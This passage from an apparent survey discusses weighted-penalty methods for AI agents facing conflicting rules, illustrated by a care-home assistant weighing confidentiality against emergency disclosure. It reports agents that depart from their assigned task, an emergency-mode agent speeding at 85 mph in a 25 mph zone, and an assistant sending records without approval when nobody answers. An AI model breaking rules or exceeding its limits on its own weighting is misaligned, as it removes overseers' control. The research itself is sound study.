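A rule adds its weight to the cost of a choice when the rule applies and the choice breaks it. The *objective* cost depends on the actual facts. The *subjective* cost is the highest cost compatible with what the agent believes.

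Engesser and Ciabattoni give the example of a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. The car must move right to let it pass, and the penalty for breaking this rule is 1. It must not move right if a cyclist is there, and the penalty for breaking that rule is 2. The car has information about the emergency vehicle but not about whether there is a cyclist.

| | Move right | Do not move right |
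|---|---|---|
| Cyclist present | 2 | 1 |
| No cyclist | 0 | 1 |
| Worst case | 2 | 1 |

The car therefore stays where it is. If no cyclist is there, this choice is objectively wrong, because the car could have obeyed both rules by moving.

The same method gives a troubling result in the care home. Suppose the assistant has no information about whether a resident is in danger. Withholding the record could carry a penalty of 8 and disclosing it carries a penalty of 3, so the assistant discloses it. It would do the same for every resident whose condition it was unsure about, however unlikely an emergency was. If the chance of an emergency were 5%, the average penalty for withholding would be only 0.4. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject averages because the situations compatible with an agent's beliefs may not be equally likely. A designer with reliable probabilities from a fall sensor could still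 use them, and the assistant would then disclose the record only if the chance of an emergency exceeded three in eight.

Engesser and Ciabattoni also suggest writing rules in terms of what the agent believes. In their revised example, the car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it has not ruled one out. The two rules never apply together, so neither needs priority. The care-home designers could likewise require disclosure only when the assistant believes there is an emergency. But if the ban still covers emergencies, the two duties still conflict, and the assistant must use the weights to choose between them.

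Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the objective and subjective costs agree if three conditions hold:

- Every available choice is compatible with the facts, beliefs and rules.
- The agent's beliefs settle which rules exist, whether they apply, and whether each choice would fulfil them.
- Those beliefs are true.

Under the first two conditions, they can also translate the subjective problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem for which efficient solvers exist. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy every hard condition and tries to satisfy the soft ones, paying the weight of each one that it breaks. For the care home, let x mean "the assistant breaks the ban" and y "the assistant breaks the emergency rule". In an emergency that the assistant knows about, the translation is:

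- Hard: x is true exactly when d is true.
- Hard: y is true exactly when d is false.
- Soft: not x, with weight 3.
- Soft: not y, with weight 8.

The solver makes d true and incurs a penalty of 3. Translating even a large set of rules takes little time, but solving the resulting problem may take longer. Engesser and Ciabattoni plan to test how well the method scales but have not yet run experiments. The cyclist example contains a real conflict when a cyclist is present, but the revised version avoids it by building the exception into the rules.

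### Tests on agents

Tummala and Inclezan (2025) tested a penalty system in answer set programming in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*. Each rule in a policy has a label, and designers can state which rules override others. Breaking a rule adds a penalty of 1 to 3 points. A person sets the agent to an emergency mode, which puts minimizing time ahead of minimizing penalties, or a non-emergency mode, which reverses that order.

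In one traffic scenario, the emergency plan took 30 units of time and collected 15 penalty points by speeding and ignoring a "Do not enter" sign. The non-emergency plan took 67 units and broke no rules. For rules that protect people, Tummala and Inclezan suggest a penalty of, for example, 50 points, together with a hard constraint that excludes any plan that breaks one. If every plan would harm someone, the constraint leaves no plan, so they suggest replacing it with a soft constraint that has the highest priority.

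In its emergency mode, an older system by Harders and Inclezan looked only for the plan with the fewest steps. In one test comparing it with a newer system, pedestrians were crossing on the agent's route. The older system drove on, while the newer one stopped for them. However, the newer system reached the crossing at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit, because its emergency mode put speed ahead of the smaller penalties.

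On 14 problems about moving through a building, the new system took less than half a second each, while the old one took two to four seconds. On 13 traffic problems, the new system, which was also choosing driving speeds, took about 4 to 19 seconds, while the old one took at most two. An improved version of the new system took about 2.6 to 6 seconds.

These tests did not include two rules that required opposite things. An agent could obey all eleven traffic rules by stopping, but it also had to reach its destination. Some rules overrode others, but the designers had already stated which. Tummala and Inclezan assume that a policy gives exactly one set of verdicts in every state and leave ambiguous policies for future work.

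The care-home clash would nevertheless fit their system. In their language, a duty to disclose and a duty not to disclose are compatible statements, so the policy would still give one set of verdicts, and the penalties would determine which act the assistant chose. A penalty applies at every step the agent breaks the rule. If the penalty for withholding help were 8 points, an assistant that waited three steps for advice would incur 24 points before sending anything.

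Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, studied agents that may depart from a user's assigned task. The study ran five agents on 1,000 simulated rescue missions. Each mission had a 20-by-20 grid, five victims, five hazard zones and a deadline of 45 time units for reaching each victim. The user assigned one victim to the agent, whose vehicle could carry two people. Entering a hazard zone broke a rule.

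The agents differed in whether they obeyed the hazard rule and whether they stopped for other victims nearby. The "dutiful" agent stopped only if it could still reach the assigned victim in time, and it made at most one such rescue per mission. In one version of the experiment, entering a hazard square added five units of time. The table gives the results without that delay.

| Agent | Obeys the hazard rule | Stops for other victims | Rescued the assigned victim |
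|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Only if the assigned rescue can still succeed | 81.1% |

Three agents never broke the hazard rule. The dutiful agent saved an average of 1.54 people per mission, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. When shortcuts through hazard zones took extra time, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6%, below the deontic agent's 81.3%. Obeying the rule also helped with the task in that version, so the version without the delay is the better test of conflict.

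It is unclear how often the conflict was unavoidable. The deontic agent failed on about 19% of the missions on which the amoral agent succeeded. In some of these failures, the assigned victim may have been reachable only through a hazard zone. In others, the agent may have missed a safe route because it replaced one move at a time and never replanned the whole route.

The simulation included conflicts between helping one person and helping another. In the main example, an agent that went to help Sheila would miss John's deadline. But the designers had already decided how each agent would respond. The dutiful agent always put its assigned victim first, so it would have passed by two other people if saving them meant losing John. Its success rate measures how well it followed that priority, but the experiment cannot show whether the priority is right.

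Similar methods exist for agents that learn by trial and error. Engesser and Ciabattoni compare their weights with those that Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan used in 2025 to design reinforcement-learning agents that comply with norms. If breaking a rule reduced the assistant's reward by the rule's weight, training would tend to favour disclosure for the same reason the solver does. Somebody would still have to choose the weights, and the assistant might not meet enough emergencies in training to learn what to do.

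### How much depends on the logic

Much of this work does not depend on how the underlying logic handles conflicting obligations. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' agents compared possible situations and followed fixed rules for changing their plans, without using a deontic logic, so the results would be the same whichever logic the designers preferred.

The weighted rule also needs little logic. To calculate the penalty for disclosure, a program only has to check which written rules apply and whether disclosure would break them. As long as it penalizes only violations of written rules, it doesn't need to derive anything else from Od and O¬d, so deontic explosion cannot affect the result. Any conflict-tolerant logic that yields both duties would give the same answer.

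The choice of logic matters more if the program penalises violations of the duties it has derived. With inheritance, a duty to disclose also yields a duty to disclose or unlock the cabinet, and a duty to disclose or sound the alarm. An assistant that did none of these things would be penalised several times for the same failure. A sceptical reasoner instead drops both clashing duties, leaving none to weigh. In the adaptive logic based on LP, the emergency rule can have no effect when written with LP's own conditional. The program would then apply only the ban and withhold the record.

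Penalizing violations of the written rules can also make up for some of the conclusions that a weak logic cannot derive. On the day of the fever, the assistant had to send the record or telephone the doctor, and it was forbidden to send the record. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic cannot express a duty to do one thing or another, but a designer could write a duty to telephone if the assistant does not send the record. Telephoning without sending the record breaks no rule, so its penalty is 0, while every other choice breaks at least one. The assistant therefore telephones, even though the logic never derives an unconditional duty to do so.

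Contradictory facts still need separate treatment, such as storing them in a paraconsistent logic. Engesser and Ciabattoni assume that an agent's beliefs are consistent, so the assistant could not believe both the fall sensor and the nurse when they disagree. The designers could have the assistant believe neither, but the worst-case rule would then lead it to disclose the record.

### Asking a person

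A program that only counts violations cannot lower its penalty by asking for help unless the nurse's decision cancels one of the duties. If a nurse approves the disclosure but the ban still stands, the assistant breaks the ban and incurs a penalty of 3, the same as if it had acted alone. If nobody answers, it incurs a penalty of 8 for withholding the record.

Designers can change this by adding a rule that the assistant must get approval before disclosing a record. If breaking that rule costs 2, the possible outcomes are:

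| Outcome | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Disclose with approval | 3 |
| Disclose without approval | 5 |
| Withhold the record | 8 |

The assistant should now ask first and, if nobody answers in time, send the record anyway. But if disclosing without approval added a penalty of 6, the total would be 9 and the assistant would keep waiting. The designers also need to set a time limit, because the weights do not determine how long the assistant can safely wait.

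### Remembering the broken duty

Whichever action the assistant chooses, it breaks a rule, and it may have to do something about that afterwards. Glavaničová and Pascucci point out that people can sometimes excuse an agent for failing to obey incompatible norms and still have good reason to record the conflict. If the same conflict appears repeatedly in the assistant's log, staff know which rule to rewrite.

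For each violation, Tummala and Inclezan's system already lists the rule, the penalty and the step at which it happened. The assistant could log that it broke the confidentiality rule by sending the record to the ambulance crew, and that the emergency rule required this disclosure.

Whether this counts as a violation depends on what the rules mean. If the emergency rule is an exception to confidentiality, the assistant has done nothing wrong. Engesser and Ciabattoni note that designers can give a more specific rule priority with a higher weight, but the total still includes the penalty for breaking the general rule. A weighted log would list a proper exception and a real breach in the same way. A system in which one rule overrides another has the opposite fault if the two duties are equal, because it doesn't record that the assistant failed to fulfil one of them. Designers could avoid both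 errors by marking exceptions in the rules and using weights only for the remaining conflicts.

A contrary-to-duty rule can then specify what the assistant must do next. For example, if it has disclosed a record against the rules, it must tell the resident. Suppose that breaking this second rule adds a penalty of 1. Disclosing the record and telling the resident then has a total penalty of 3, while disclosing it and staying silent has a total penalty of 4. Engesser and Ciabattoni note that breaking both rules always carries a higher penalty than breaking only the first, whatever positive weights the designers choose. But the assistant can tell the resident only after the emergency, so the module has to store the disclosure as a fact and check the second rule again later.

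Telling the resident would be sensible even if the disclosure was a proper exception, because people usually want to know who has seen their medical records. The assistant could also ask the ambulance service to delete its copy when it no longer needs it. If the assistant had withheld the record instead, its duty to help would continue as long as the crew could use the information.

An apology is harder to justify, because apologizing usually means admitting fault. The assistant could not have obeyed both rules, and the people who wrote them could have prevented the conflict. So it seems more appropriate for the care home to apologize and for the assistant to give an accurate account of what happened.
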